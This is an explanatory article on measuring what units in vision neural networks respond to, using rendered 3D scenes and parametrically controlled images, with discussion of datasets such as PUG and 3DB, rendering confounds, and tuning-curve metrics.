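# Rendered 3D scenes and parametrically controlled images for measuring what vision units respond to

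## Why controlled images are needed to find out what a unit responds to

Rendered stimuli are images that researchers show to a vision model to learn which properties of a scene affect it. A renderer is software that computes these images from a description of objects, materials, lights and a camera. It can draw the same dog forty times, turned a few degrees further each time, while the lawn and the sun's position stay the same. If a unit's output changes across those images, the dog's rotation caused the change, because the experimenter changed nothing else in the scene.

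The vision models covered here are neural networks that take in an image and output a class label, a caption or a numerical summary. Between input and output, they compute many intermediate numbers, layer by layer. A unit is one of these numbers, read at the same place in the network for every image, and its value for a given image is called its activation. A unit may be the output of a single neuron. It may also be a channel of a convolutional network, which is a small filter applied at every position of the image, with the results pooled into one value. Or it may be a feature that a second, separately trained network extracts from a layer. This second network is usually a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the layer's output as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. Units don't come with labels describing what they respond to, so researchers have to work out what in an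 image changes a unit's activation.

### Descriptions from the strongest photographs

The usual way to find out what a unit responds to is to run many photographs through the network, sort them by the unit's activation, and describe what the top few have in common. Language models now write most of these descriptions. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, describe the standard version, which averages a feature's activation over all positions in each image, keeps the highest-scoring images (five in their experiments), and asks a vision-language model what they share. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) instead gives a language model captions of image patches, each with an activation score from 0 to 10. Brain researchers use much the same method. In *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a language model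 compares captions of the 15 images that excite a monkey's visual neuron most with captions of the 15 that excite it least.

Take an invented example, unit 217 of an image classifier. Its nine strongest photographs all show dogs. The dogs happen to face left, and they stand on grass in sunlight, as dogs in photographs often do. "Dog" is the obvious description, but "dog facing left" fits the nine pictures equally well, and so does "furry thing on grass". The three descriptions part company only on pictures that are missing from the top nine:

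| Picture | If 217 responds to "dog" | If to "dog facing left" | If to "furry thing on grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog facing left, on grass | high | high | high |
| Dog facing right, on grass | high | low | high |
| Dog facing left, on tiles | high | high | low |
| Fur cushion on grass | low | low | high |

All nine photographs belong in the first row. A bigger collection helps only to the extent that it contains rare cases, such as fur cushions on lawns. Ferrando and colleagues found that descriptions improved as the pool of images grew, with diminishing returns, especially beyond about 15,000 images. *DiG-IN* (2023) points out the opposite problem, that the images that strongly excite a unit usually differ in many respects, so a reader has to guess which shared property matters.

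Real units have misled people in this way. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on the image classifier GoogLeNet, discusses a unit that seemed at first to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. Further images suggested that it responded to fur texture, and one of the photographs that excited it showed a spoon close enough to dog fur in colour and texture. The article's captions express the same doubt about other units in the network, which might respond to baseballs or stripes, animal faces or snouts, and clouds or fluffiness.

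Ferrando and colleagues compared the standard descriptions of features, based on the top photographs for each feature, with descriptions they obtained by steering. To steer, they fed the network a blank white image, artificially added one feature to its internal state, and asked the attached language model to describe the image. They then examined the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most. In the vision encoder of the model InternVL3, 125 of the 300 showed what they call contextual bias, in which the description from top photographs named an animal but steering pointed to the background. Because they chose the features with the sharpest disagreement, this share does not estimate how common the bias is among features in general. The count was 125 when a heatmap marked the active regions of the photographs, but only 19 when they blacked out every patch where the feature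 was inactive.

Blacking out the lawn would help a lot in finding out what unit 217 responds to, but it cannot separate properties that occupy the same pixels. Breed, fur, pose and the light on the coat all lie inside the dog's outline.

*From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) studied 260 visual concepts and the regions of human cortex that respond strongly to each. It used an image-editing model to remove the concept from a picture while changing the rest as little as possible, then checked whether the response dropped. Over 70% of the representations identified by strong activation failed to show a response specific to the concept. That figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the responses to edited pictures are predictions from a model of brain activity rather than measurements. The scoring is also demanding, since it compares each original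 with whichever of its edits produced the highest response. Even so, a strong response to pictures of a thing is weak evidence that the thing itself causes the response.

Studying a unit's top images also makes people only slightly better at predicting what it will do. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, participants had to say which of two square patches, placed over different parts of a picture, would change a unit's activation more. They were right 60% of the time with no reference images and 66 to 67% of the time with natural examples. Images optimised pixel by pixel to excite the unit did no better, at 67%.

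### Setting a factor and watching the response

The photographs for unit 217 lack variation chosen by an experimenter. A scene factor is a property of the scene that the experimenter sets, such as the dog's yaw (its rotation about the vertical axis), the direction of the light, the texture of the coat, or the ground. A level is one of the values a factor takes in an experiment, such as a yaw of 30 degrees, or tiles instead of grass.

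Controlled images can separate features that tend to occur together in photographs. Suppose a unit outputs 5 when a furry animal of any species stands on grass and 1 when the animal stands anywhere else. Suppose also that 80% of the dogs in a photo collection are on grass, but only 10% of the cats. The unit's average activation is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 for dogs and 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 for cats. The dog average is three times as high only because more of the dogs were photographed on grass, but someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the unit responds more strongly to dogs. In a rendered scene, the animal and the ground can be changed separately. Replacing a dog on a lawn with a cat leaves the activation at 5, while changing the lawn to tiles lowers it to 1.

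In symbols, let *v* be the level of the factor under study, *c* the settings of everything else in the scene, R(*v*, *c*) the rendered image, and *a* the unit's activation. The experiment measures

T(*v*) = *a*(R(*v*, *c*)), with *c* fixed,

whereas sorting photographs gives the average of *a* over all pictures in which the factor happens to have level *v*. In that average *c* shifts along with *v*, and the effects of both end up in one number.

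An analyst can control for background in photographs by comparing only dogs on grass with cats on grass. This kind of matching requires that somebody has labelled the property and that each group has enough pictures. The matched pictures will still differ in camera height, time of day, pose and much else.

Two other remedies also involve an intervention. Steering changes the network's internal state, so it shows the effects of a feature being active, not what in an image activates it. These can differ, and in Ferrando and colleagues' tests, images generated from steering descriptions activated the features less reliably than images generated from the standard descriptions. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) instead has an image generator draw the proposed concept and counts how often the unit responds strongly. This catches descriptions that are plainly wrong, but it helps less with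 unit 217, because a generator trained on photographs may also put its dogs on lawns.

A tuning curve plots T(*v*) over all the levels tested. The term comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, compare a tuned neuron, which responds within a band of some stimulus variable, to a radio receiver picking out one station. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, interpret a peak at some level as selectivity for that level and a flat curve as invariance, meaning that the response changes little or not at all when the factor changes.

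A unit is invariant only to a particular factor, over the levels tested. If unit 217 gives the same output for a dog at every yaw, it is invariant to yaw, but it may still depend heavily on the ground. A unit that outputs zero for every picture also has a flat curve, so a flat curve is informative only if something in the scene is known to excite the unit. A curve with a peak can be ambiguous too. Kriegeskorte and Wei give the example of a neuron tuned to orientation, which can respond equally to two stimuli that lie the same distance on either side of its preferred one. If unit 217 instead had a preferred yaw, an activation of 3 could mean that the dog was turned 20 degrees to either side of it.

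Virgili and Marre acknowledge that experimenters can use this method to test only features they already suspect matter. If nobody thinks to vary the dog's coat, rotating the dog will not reveal that the unit responds to fur. The photographs that activate a unit most strongly are still useful for suggesting which features to test. A single tuning curve also describes only part of a unit's behavior. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream*, treat classic tuning curves as slices through a landscape of many more dimensions, and a curve measured with the dog on grass may not resemble one measured with the dog on tiles.

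### From edges on a screen to game engines

The approach is much older than the networks. Kriegeskorte and Wei cite David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from cats as the classic case. The firing of many cells in the cats' primary visual cortex depended on the position and orientation of an edge. Solid objects are harder to show at a chosen angle than edges are, and for a long time researchers controlled their pose by photographing them on a turntable. In 1996 Nene, Nayar and Murase of Columbia University documented COIL-100, a set of images of 100 objects. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, each object was photographed every 5 degrees against a black background, giving 72 images per object and 7,200 in all. NYU's *NORB*, from 2004, also varied camera height and lighting. A stereo pair of cameras photographed 50 toys from 36 azimuths and 9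 elevations under 6 lighting conditions, producing 194,400 images.

Fifty toys took that much work, and still nobody could adjust the objects themselves. Pinto, Barhomi and colleagues turned to synthetic recognition tasks, arguing that standard benchmarks of natural images can fail to test whether a system copes with changes of position, size, pose and lighting. Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, then used rendered images to study the inside of trained networks. They rendered computer-aided design (CAD) models from an online database, including 1,261 chairs and 485 cars, under 36 viewing angles, 36 light positions and 125 colours, and recorded the responses of whole layers in three networks. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, plotted how single units responded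 as a scooter, a human head and a bent-wire shape turned in depth, and compared the curves with published ones from monkey neurons.

These early renders looked artificial. Aubry and Russell's objects, for example, had matte surfaces. Game engines made renders more realistic. Simulators for driving and indoor scenes used them first, and *PUG* (2023), a family of datasets from Meta, later used the Unreal Engine to produce images for general research on vision models, such as the same elephant on a road and in a museum.

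Researchers also use simpler pictures than full scenes, and for some units these are the better choice. A grating (a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes) has an orientation, a stripe width, a phase and a contrast, and a few lines of code can set each exactly. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) uses gratings of 60 by 80 pixels to test units in models of the mouse visual cortex. *Curve Detectors* uses drawn curves to test the invariances of a group of neurons in the classifier InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) tested sparse-autoencoder features with such curves at a range of orientations and radii, and found some features that respond to orientations no known neuron covered. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) did something similar for vision transformers, a newer type of network. Aubry and Russell also used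 a black rectangle on a white background, varying its position and proportions. The public dataset dSprites contains similar images of small white squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in size, rotation and position.

Flat patterns have no far side to turn into view and cast no shadows, so yaw and light direction cannot be varied in them. Gratings would probably also reveal little about unit 217, which may stay near zero for all of them. Virgili and Marre note that retinal cell types that respond alike to simple stimuli can turn out to compute different things when the stimuli are more natural. A 3D scene covers more of the factors that matter to units like 217, but it has many more settings to hold constant.

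### Unit, layer and final answer

Researchers can use the same images to measure a single unit, as Tripp did, all the units of a layer together, as Aubry and Russell did, or only the model's final answer, as *PUG* does when it counts correct classifications. Suppose that unit 217 is active for dogs facing left and a neighbouring unit is active for dogs facing right. As the rendered dog turns round, each unit's activation goes from one extreme to the other and the layer's overall pattern changes a great deal, yet the classifier may answer "dog" throughout. A test of the final answer would correctly show that the answer is invariant to yaw, but it would miss the changes in the units.

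A layer-level result also does not settle what the layer's individual units do. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that the tuning of individual neurons determines the distances between a population's responses to different stimuli, but that differently tuned sets of neurons can produce the same distances. The curve neurons of InceptionV1 have been studied at both levels. Earlier work characterised them one at a time, and Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, found that they all read from a single continuous structure in the layer's activity.

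A classifier's output can be read as logits, which are its scores for each class, or as the probabilities computed from them, which sum to one. *Feature Visualization* warns that the easiest way to raise the probability of a class is often to reduce the evidence for other classes. If the probability of "dog" rises when a lawn replaces the tiles in an image, the lawn may have added evidence for "dog" or only reduced the evidence for "cat", and the experimenter needs the logits to tell which.

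## How a renderer produces images that differ in one factor

In the expression *a*(R(*v*, *c*)), R is the renderer, and the picture it draws depends on several kinds of input. A mesh describes an object's shape as a surface of small polygons, usually triangles. Materials specify how that surface reflects light, and often take their colours from a texture, an image wrapped around the mesh. Lights have a position, a colour and a power, and the camera has a position, a direction and a field of view. The background can be a flat colour, a panoramic photograph or a full 3D environment with its own meshes. Researchers usually buy or download ready-made objects, materials or environments, called assets, rather than model everything themselves.

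A script then sets everything the assets don't specify, using a list of numbers called a parameter vector. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) uses nine numbers: the camera's azimuth, elevation, distance and roll, the light's azimuth, elevation and power, and the background's hue and saturation. To study camera azimuth, the experimenter changes only that number. *HumanPhys* (2026), a benchmark for visual reasoning, also controls lamps with a script. Its scene files contain 27 point lights. Before each render, the script sets them all to zero and then turns one on at 1,000 watts, so no light from the other lamps and no ambient light reaches the subject.

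Two families of methods turn the description into pixels. A rasteriser works out which pixels each triangle covers, keeps the surface nearest to the camera at each pixel, and colours it with a formula for the light falling on it directly. This is fast, but shadows and reflections need extra techniques. A ray tracer follows rays from the camera into the scene and computes how light reaches the points they hit. Path tracing, its most thorough form, averages many randomly chosen light paths for each pixel, so one calculation produces soft shadows, reflections and effects such as the green light reflected from a lawn onto a dog's belly. The free 3D program Blender includes both a path tracer, Cycles, and a rasteriser, EEVEE. *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026) uses Cycles for pictures of spacecraft, accepting much longer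 render times for more realistic lighting. Unreal Engine, which Epic Games built for video games, usually rasterises but can also path-trace.

Random paths leave a fine grain in the image, and the grain can differ between two renders of the same scene. Averaging more paths or applying a denoising filter reduces it. *PreferenceScene* (2026), a system for furnishing virtual rooms, allows up to 128 samples per pixel, while *HumanPhys* denoises its frames. An experimenter can render one scene several times with different random seeds to measure how much a unit's activation varies from grain alone, since a yaw effect smaller than that variation is weak evidence that the unit responds to yaw.

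The virtual camera can also introduce unintended differences between images. Many game engines adjust exposure automatically, as a phone camera does, so a brighter lawn would make the dog darker in the image. *PreferenceScene* prevents this by rendering every scene without exposure adjustment or white balance.

The renderer computes which surface is visible at each pixel, so it can also save this information as labels. These usually include a mask, which marks the pixels belonging to each object, and a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel. Together with the parameter vector, these labels describe the image exactly, so nobody has to annotate it by hand.

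### Inside Meta's PUG

*PUG* describes how researchers at Meta used Unreal Engine 5, a game engine, to produce test images. They imported assets from Epic's marketplace and from Sketchfab, a website where 3D artists share their work. They then added controls for the properties they wanted to vary and compiled each environment into a Linux program that runs on an ordinary GPU cluster. The user writes the scene settings in JSON, a plain-text format of names and values. A Python library called TorchMultiverse sends these settings to the program over WebRTC, a protocol best known for video calls in web browsers. Once the settings are in place, the user sends a command that freezes the scene and receives an image. Without freezing, moving objects such as leaves could change position between requests.

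Rendering a 512 by 512 pixel image takes about one second on a V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. Meta's team rendered the 215,040 images of PUG: Animals in about an hour on 64 GPUs in parallel. This is consistent with the time per image, since an average of 3,360 images per GPU would take 56 minutes.

The team released four datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Contents | Choice of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
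| PUG: Animals | 215,040 | 70 animals on 64 backgrounds | every combination |
| PUG: ImageNet | 88,328 | 724 assets from 151 classes | one factor changed at a time |
| PUG: SPAR | 43,560 | empty scenes, single animals and pairs | every combination, with one exception |
| PUG: AR4T | about 250,000 for training, 23,216 for testing | captioned scenes with one or two objects | random sample |

PUG: Animals contains 215,040 images, one for each combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four camera yaws and four textures (the animal's own coat, sky, grass and asphalt). Each species has one mesh.

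PUG: ImageNet takes its classes from ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes that many classifiers are trained on. Each asset appears in 122 images: 64 vary the background, 18 the camera orientation, 18 the object orientation, 6 the size, 9 the texture and 7 the light. *PUG* also mentions seven sizes and, in one place, ten textures, but only the counts given here, which come from the levels it lists, add up to the published total of 724 × 122 images.

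In these images, the factor labelled "light intensity" actually changes the light's colour, which can be white, blue, green, red, cyan, magenta or yellow. The team varied the light in an opera house scene, but varied pose, size and texture on a salt flat, the plainest of the backgrounds. The right baseline for a picture in red light is therefore the white-light picture from the opera house, since the default picture on the salt flat also differs in background. Object yaw takes the values 0, 45, 135, 180, 225 and 270 degrees, which leaves out 90 and 315.

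SPAR (scene, position, attribute and relation) is a dataset for testing vision-language models, which match pictures with captions. It uses 32 animals and 10 backgrounds, and places animals left and right or top and bottom, sometimes coloured blue and red or covered in grass and stone. The exception in the table is that the blue or grass-covered animal always stands on the left, so in those pairs a unit that responds to blue animals would look the same as one that responds to animals on the left.

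AR4T (attributes and relations for training) is for fine-tuning such models rather than testing them. Two details of its construction are worth copying in any experiment. Sketchfab artists work at very different scales, so the script first rescales each asset so that its longest edge has a standard length. It also shifts each object by a small random amount, so that a model can't infer the relation in the caption from the exact coordinates.

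As far as the records show, PUG is a finished collection. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists download links for archives of 78, 27, 16 and 97 GB, in the order of the table. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, also has copies, including Facebook's *PUG_Animals* and Meta's *PUG_SPAR*. The index dates the last change to Meta's code repository to 4 April 2024, but it copied its record that same day, so it would not show any later changes. The latest change listed for the SPAR copy was automatic and dates from March 2024. Researchers have continued to use the images, and *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) built its test sets from 43,520 of them. It names PUG: Animals as the source, but it describes images of two animals from 32 species on 10 backgrounds, which fits SPAR.

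Meta committed to hosting the datasets, but also to withdrawing older versions if an artist asks for an asset to be removed, so anyone who wants to repeat an experiment later should keep a copy. The repository contains scripts for requesting images from a running environment and instructions for building one. Anyone who needs a view missing from the pre-rendered images, such as a yaw of 90 degrees, has to build the environment themselves, so Galella and colleagues classify PUG: ImageNet as a set of pre-rendered images without on-demand rendering.

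### 3DB and controls that users write themselves

An older system, *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021), provides a renderer that users can extend instead of a fixed set of images. It connects Blender to any vision model the user wants to examine. The user collects meshes and environments, chooses which properties may vary, and picks a search policy, such as a grid, that determines which combinations to render. Once the user loads the vision model, the system renders the scenes, runs the model on each and logs the results for display in a dashboard.

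The properties that vary are called controls. Rendered controls change the scene before Blender draws it, for example by turning the object, and post-processor controls change the finished picture, for example by blurring it. Each rendered control is a function that takes a 3D scene and some parameters and returns a new 3D scene, so users can apply several in sequence. For example, they can put an orange in front of a mountain and then zoom in, and still know which control settings produced the image.

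Users can also write their own controls. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that a classifier recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. Mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, so they suspected that the contents mattered. They wrote a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and rendered it from viewpoints that show the interior. The predictions depended on the liquid. One of them went from the idea to the result in less than a day. This test isn't possible with PUG's published images, because they don't include the contents of a mug as a factor.

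Leclerc and colleagues needed about 15 seconds on CPUs to render one image with a complex environment. They reached about 100 images per second by sending scenes to many machines at once, which implies about 1,500 renders under way at any moment. Users can replace Blender with a rasteriser for speed, or with Mitsuba, a research renderer, for more accurate light. 3DB can save masks, depth maps and a map that links each pixel to a point on the object's surface. With this last map, a user can work out how often the classifier is right when, for example, the mug's handle is in view.

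### Tools from 2026

MAPS is the closest successor to PUG: ImageNet. It includes 2,618 meshes from 560 ImageNet classes and an open Blender script that can render new images with each of the nine parameters set to any value in a continuous range. It does not yet vary texture, occlusion or the ground, all of which matter for a unit like 217.

*LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Unreal Engine 5 and removes much of the labour that PUG required. Unreal stores assets in several formats that normally need different commands, but LychSim lets a user add, move or delete any object with the same few lines of Python. Besides a mask of each object's visible pixels, it reports what fraction of the object is hidden by others and what fraction lies outside the frame. It also records the settings for light, fog and rain. An AI agent can build a scene from a written description through the Model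 Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to software. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4, some layouts were physically implausible or had colliding objects. Agents may save time setting up a default scene, but a person should inspect it before a script varies the factors. Ma and colleagues have announced a public release of the source code.

*Isekai3D SDG* (Karp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's platform for video-game footage. Unreal records what happens in a scene and then replays it under any camera or render settings, so the same moment can yield a dozen images that differ only in viewpoint. The platform also saves the components of each image separately, including the surface colours without lighting (albedo) and the light arriving at each surface (irradiance). The full installation takes about 1 TB, but a packaged version runs without the Unreal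 editor. For Blender users, *VisionSIM* (2026) provides a simpler programming interface and spreads rendering over several computers.

### One scene factor changes many image properties

Exact control of the scene doesn't give exact control of the image. Suppose that the dog covers 24% of the picture when it stands side-on and 10% when it faces the camera, and that its coat has a brightness of 0.2 and the lawn 0.5. If *A* is the share of the picture that the dog covers, the mean brightness is

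*A* × 0.2 + (1 − *A*) × 0.5,

which gives 0.428 for the dog side-on and 0.47 for the dog facing the camera. A unit that responded to nothing but mean brightness would still have a yaw tuning curve. The experimenter changed only the yaw, and the yaw did cause the change in activation, but it did so by way of the dog's visible area.

Turning the dog also changes its shading. The light a matte surface receives from a light source is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the source's direction and the line perpendicular to the surface. A flank that faces the sun gets the full amount, the same flank turned 60 degrees away gets half, and beyond 90 degrees it gets no direct sunlight. As the dog turns, its outline, its shadow and the bright and dark areas of its coat all change together.

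Moving the camera around the dog gives the same sequence of outlines as rotating the dog. The shading on a matte coat stays the same because the sun doesn't move relative to the dog, but in a full 3D environment a different part of the garden appears behind the animal. Two experiments that both report "yaw" can therefore differ in whether the shading or the background also changed.

Moving the light changes contrast because shadows lengthen and highlights shift. It can also change colour, since a surface turned away from the sun receives mostly bluish light from the sky. PUG's coloured lights differ in brightness as well as hue. By the standard weights for screen colours, a grey surface under pure blue light has about 7% of the luminance (brightness as the eye perceives it) that it has under white light, while pure green gives about 72%. A unit that responds more strongly to green light than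 to blue in these images may therefore be responding to brightness rather than hue.

Backgrounds also light the object. 3DB can place an object inside a panoramic photograph that serves as both backdrop and light source, and Leclerc and colleagues used 408 such photographs. Replacing a beach with a workshop then changes both the light on a mug and the view behind it. Even with a fixed sun, a lawn and a tiled floor reflect different colours onto a dog's belly.

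### Remedies for the side effects

Lighting and background settings can reduce some side effects before rendering. *Advancing Digital Twin Generation Through a Novel Simulation Framework and Quantitative Benchmarking* (2026) surrounds the object with six large lights arranged as a cube to light it evenly from every side. Turning the object then changes its shading much less, though its outline still changes and the picture loses the natural look of sunlight. Blender can also light the scene with one panorama while showing the camera a different background, so the background can change without changing the lighting.

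Luminance can also be matched afterwards. Let *p* be the luminance of a pixel on the dog, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation over all the dog's pixels in that image. The adjusted value is

*p*′ = μ₀ + (σ₀ / σ)(*p* − μ),

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for every image in the series. The dog then has the same average brightness and contrast at every yaw. The adjustment works best on the raw light values, before the software compresses them for display, and Isekai3D can save images in that form. Matching the whole picture instead would spoil the background. To raise the side-on image from 0.428 to 0.47, the experimenter would have to multiply every pixel by about 1.1, and the lawn would go from 0.5 to 0.55 in that image alone. Matching the dog's pixels leaves the lawn untouched, but the mean of the whole picture still varies with the dog's area.

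The object's mask supplies the pixels for this calculation and also gives the visible area. An experimenter can use that area to move the camera closer when the dog faces it, so that the dog always fills the same share of the picture. The dog's parts then appear larger from the front than from the side, so it makes sense to run the series with and without this adjustment and check whether the tuning curve stays the same. Masks also reveal images in which something hides the object. Meta's team did not filter such images out of PUG.

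Another option is to produce the side effect alone by editing a finished image. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) lists nine such edits, which approximate a lighting change by adjusting brightness, contrast, saturation, hue or gamma (the curve that sets how dark the midtones look). They apply the same adjustment to the whole picture, whereas moving a lamp affects each surface differently, so they are poor substitutes for moving a lamp but useful as controls. If dimming the picture by the right amount reproduces the unit's response to a new light direction, brightness is probably enough to explain that response.

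Control renders without the object serve a similar purpose. If the camera circles an empty lawn and unit 217's activation follows the same curve as before, the dog didn't cause that curve. SPAR includes such empty scenes. *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* (2026), which simulates laboratory plates, renders the background and the objects in separate layers, which also makes it easy to leave an object out. Subtracting the activation for the empty scene from the activation for the full one doesn't isolate the dog's contribution exactly, because a network's response to a dog on a lawn need not equal the sum of its responses to the dog and the lawn separately. An intermediate control keeps the mesh but gives it a plain grey material, as one of PUG's textures does, which removes the fur pattern and preserves the outline and shading.

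None of these steps helps if the mesh itself is odd. A single dog model may have an unusually dark muzzle or a stiff pose, and a unit may respond to that. Using several meshes per class shows whether a result holds across dogs or only for one dog model. MAPS has a median of four meshes per class, and PUG: ImageNet has almost five on average. PUG: Animals has one mesh per species, so researchers can't tell whether a unit responds to the species or to that particular mesh.

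### What the available assets rule out

Artists make 3D models to meet demand from games and films, so the available models are not a representative sample of the world. MAPS covers more than 80% of ImageNet's musical instruments, furniture and vehicles but only about 13% of its mammals, largely because it includes just 5 of the 118 dog breeds. More specific categories are scarcer in general. Galella and colleagues found that the odds of inclusion fall by about 24% with each level down in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its classes. The same bias appears in PUG's backgrounds, which include elven ruins, a space hangar and a science-fiction city.

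Neither PUG nor MAPS has both the dog and the grass needed to test unit 217. PUG has grass, and its lists of animals and classes include a wolf, a fox and a cat, but no dog. MAPS has dogs, but its backgrounds are plain colours. An experimenter would have to buy 3D models of a dog and a garden and build the scene.

Existing assets vary in quality, and the PUG team warns of this for everything it took from Sketchfab. Leclerc and colleagues scanned some real objects and had to correct the materials by hand. Scanning from photographs can't capture how metallic or reflective a surface is, and it tends to record reflections as part of the surface's colour. When an object scanned this way turns, its highlights turn with it. Moving assets between programs can also damage their materials, which is one reason Ma and colleagues stay within Unreal.

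A weak response may mean only that the model doesn't recognise the asset under any settings, so this is worth checking first. Galella and colleagues searched for camera, light and background settings under which at least one of three classifiers named each mesh correctly. Five of the 2,618 meshes failed at first, mostly long objects such as a bullet train and a chain, which filled too few pixels even at the shortest camera distance allowed. When the camera came closer, a classifier recognised all five.

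Licences limit what researchers can share. PUG's images carry a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use, with an added ban on using them to train generative models. To access Unreal's source code, users must have an Epic Games account and accept the company's licence, and marketplace assets carry further terms. Each mesh in MAPS keeps the licence its creator chose, which the dataset records. Karp and colleagues had to acquire more than 245 environments under their respective licences. A laboratory that wants others to reproduce its stimuli can publish its parameter vectors and a list of assets, as Meta did for PUG, but the licences may not allow it to share the meshes.

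## Measuring the tuning of a single unit

Suppose an experimenter has bought 3D models of a dog and a garden and built the scene needed to test unit 217. To measure the unit's yaw tuning, they choose a default scene, turn the dog through a series of angles, record the unit's response to each image as a single number, and repeat the series with other dogs. Each step involves a choice that can change the shape of the tuning curve.

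### From a default scene to a tuning curve

The default scene has to excite the unit, because a unit that is silent at the start often stays silent throughout. A good first step is to copy one of the photographs that excite the unit most, as closely as the assets allow, and compare the two activations. If the photograph produces an activation of 9 and the render produces 0.3, the scene lacks something the unit responds to, and turning the dog is unlikely to supply it. With simple stimuli, the experimenter can search for the default instead. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* first tested each unit on a full grid of gratings to find the orientation and stripe width that excited it most, then varied the contrast with those two settings fixed at their best values.

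The levels must be close enough together to catch a narrow peak. *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026), a study of vision transformers, uses gratings at 36 orientations, one every 5 degrees. Most yaw levels in PUG: ImageNet are 45 degrees apart. If a unit's response drops to half its maximum at 20 degrees from its peak, and the peak falls midway between two of those levels, both measurements are below half the maximum and the unit looks much weaker than it is.

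The next step is to get one number per image. A convolutional channel outputs one value for each position, and a transformer unit outputs one for each image patch. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, read only the central position, since the same filter is applied at every position. Mohan and colleagues average over all patches. To get one number for a whole image, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* takes the highest patch value.

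These methods can give different curves for the same unit. Take a map of 7 by 7 positions in which unit 217 outputs 7 wherever there is a dog's head and 0 elsewhere. A small head that covers one position gives a mean of 7/49, or 0.14, and a larger head that covers four positions gives 0.57. The maximum is 7 in both cases. The mean therefore shows a size tuning that the filter itself doesn't have, while the central reading would depend on where in the picture the head was. A single odd patch can determine the maximum. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) also reports features that are active outside the part of the image that excites them, so the patch with the highest value may not contain that part. If the mean and the maximum give curves of different shapes, the experimenter should look at the maps.

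Many networks also replace negative values with zero before passing them on. Recording the value before this step shows whether a unit with zero output was close to responding. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) recorded this value for neuron 3b:379 of InceptionV1. It averaged about −200 over the image dataset and was above zero in only 11% of cases.

The experimenter then repeats the sweep with other assets and plots the average curve with its spread. A network returns the same activation for the same image every time, so the spread reflects differences between the dogs. In brain recordings, a neuron's firing varies from one presentation to the next, so the monkey data that Pospisil and colleagues used had three to five presentations of most shapes. Plotting each dog's curve as well helps because the average can hide how the unit responds to individual dogs. If the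 unit's activation is 6 for one dog from the front and 2 in profile, and the reverse for another, the average is a flat line at 4.

Each unit has its own range of activation, so you can't judge from the raw activation alone whether a peak is large for that unit. Cammarata and colleagues therefore express responses in standard deviations of the neuron's activation over ordinary images.

### Reducing a curve to a few numbers

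Comparing hundreds of units by eye is impractical, so researchers summarise each curve. The table lists four common measures. An octave is a doubling, so a width of two octaves covers a fourfold range of sizes.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred level | the *v* at which T(*v*) is highest | responses of 2, 6 and 3 at yaws of 0, 30 and 60 degrees give 30 degrees |
| Half-height width for size | log₂(*s*₂ / *s*₁), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the sizes on either side of the peak at which the response is half the peak | 50 and 100 pixels give 1 octave |
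| Tuning depth | (front − profile) / (front + profile) | responses of 6 and 2 give 0.5 |
| Stability of object preferences | correlation between the responses to a set of objects at two sizes | 4, 2 and 1 for small objects and 8, 4 and 2 for large ones give 1 |

Tuning depth uses only two points of the curve, the responses to the front and profile views. A unit that peaks at 45 degrees but has a response of 3 to both of these views has a depth of zero, the same as a unit with a flat curve. The formula also assumes that responses are never negative. If the response is 6 from the front and −2 in profile, the depth is 2, which is outside the intended range of −1 to 1.

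For orientation, Mohan and colleagues use an index that takes in the whole curve:

OSI = | Σ *r*(θ) e^(2*i*θ) | / Σ *r*(θ).

Each response *r*(θ) becomes an arrow whose length is the response and whose direction is twice the orientation. The angle doubles because a grating looks the same when turned by 180 degrees. The index is the length of the sum of the arrows, divided by their total length. Responses of 4, 2, 0 and 2 at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees give arrows of 4 to the right, 2 up, 0 to the left and 2 down. Their sum has length 4 and their total length is 8, so the index is 0.5. Yaw repeats only after a full turn, so the same index for yaw would use θ instead of 2θ. A unit that responds equally to the left and right profiles of a dog would then score zero because its two arrows cancel, and the index alone couldn't distinguish it from a unit that ignores yaw.

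The correlation in the last row of the table measures a weaker kind of invariance than a flat curve does. In the example, every response doubles when the objects grow, so the activation depends on size, but the order and proportions of the unit's responses to the objects stay the same.

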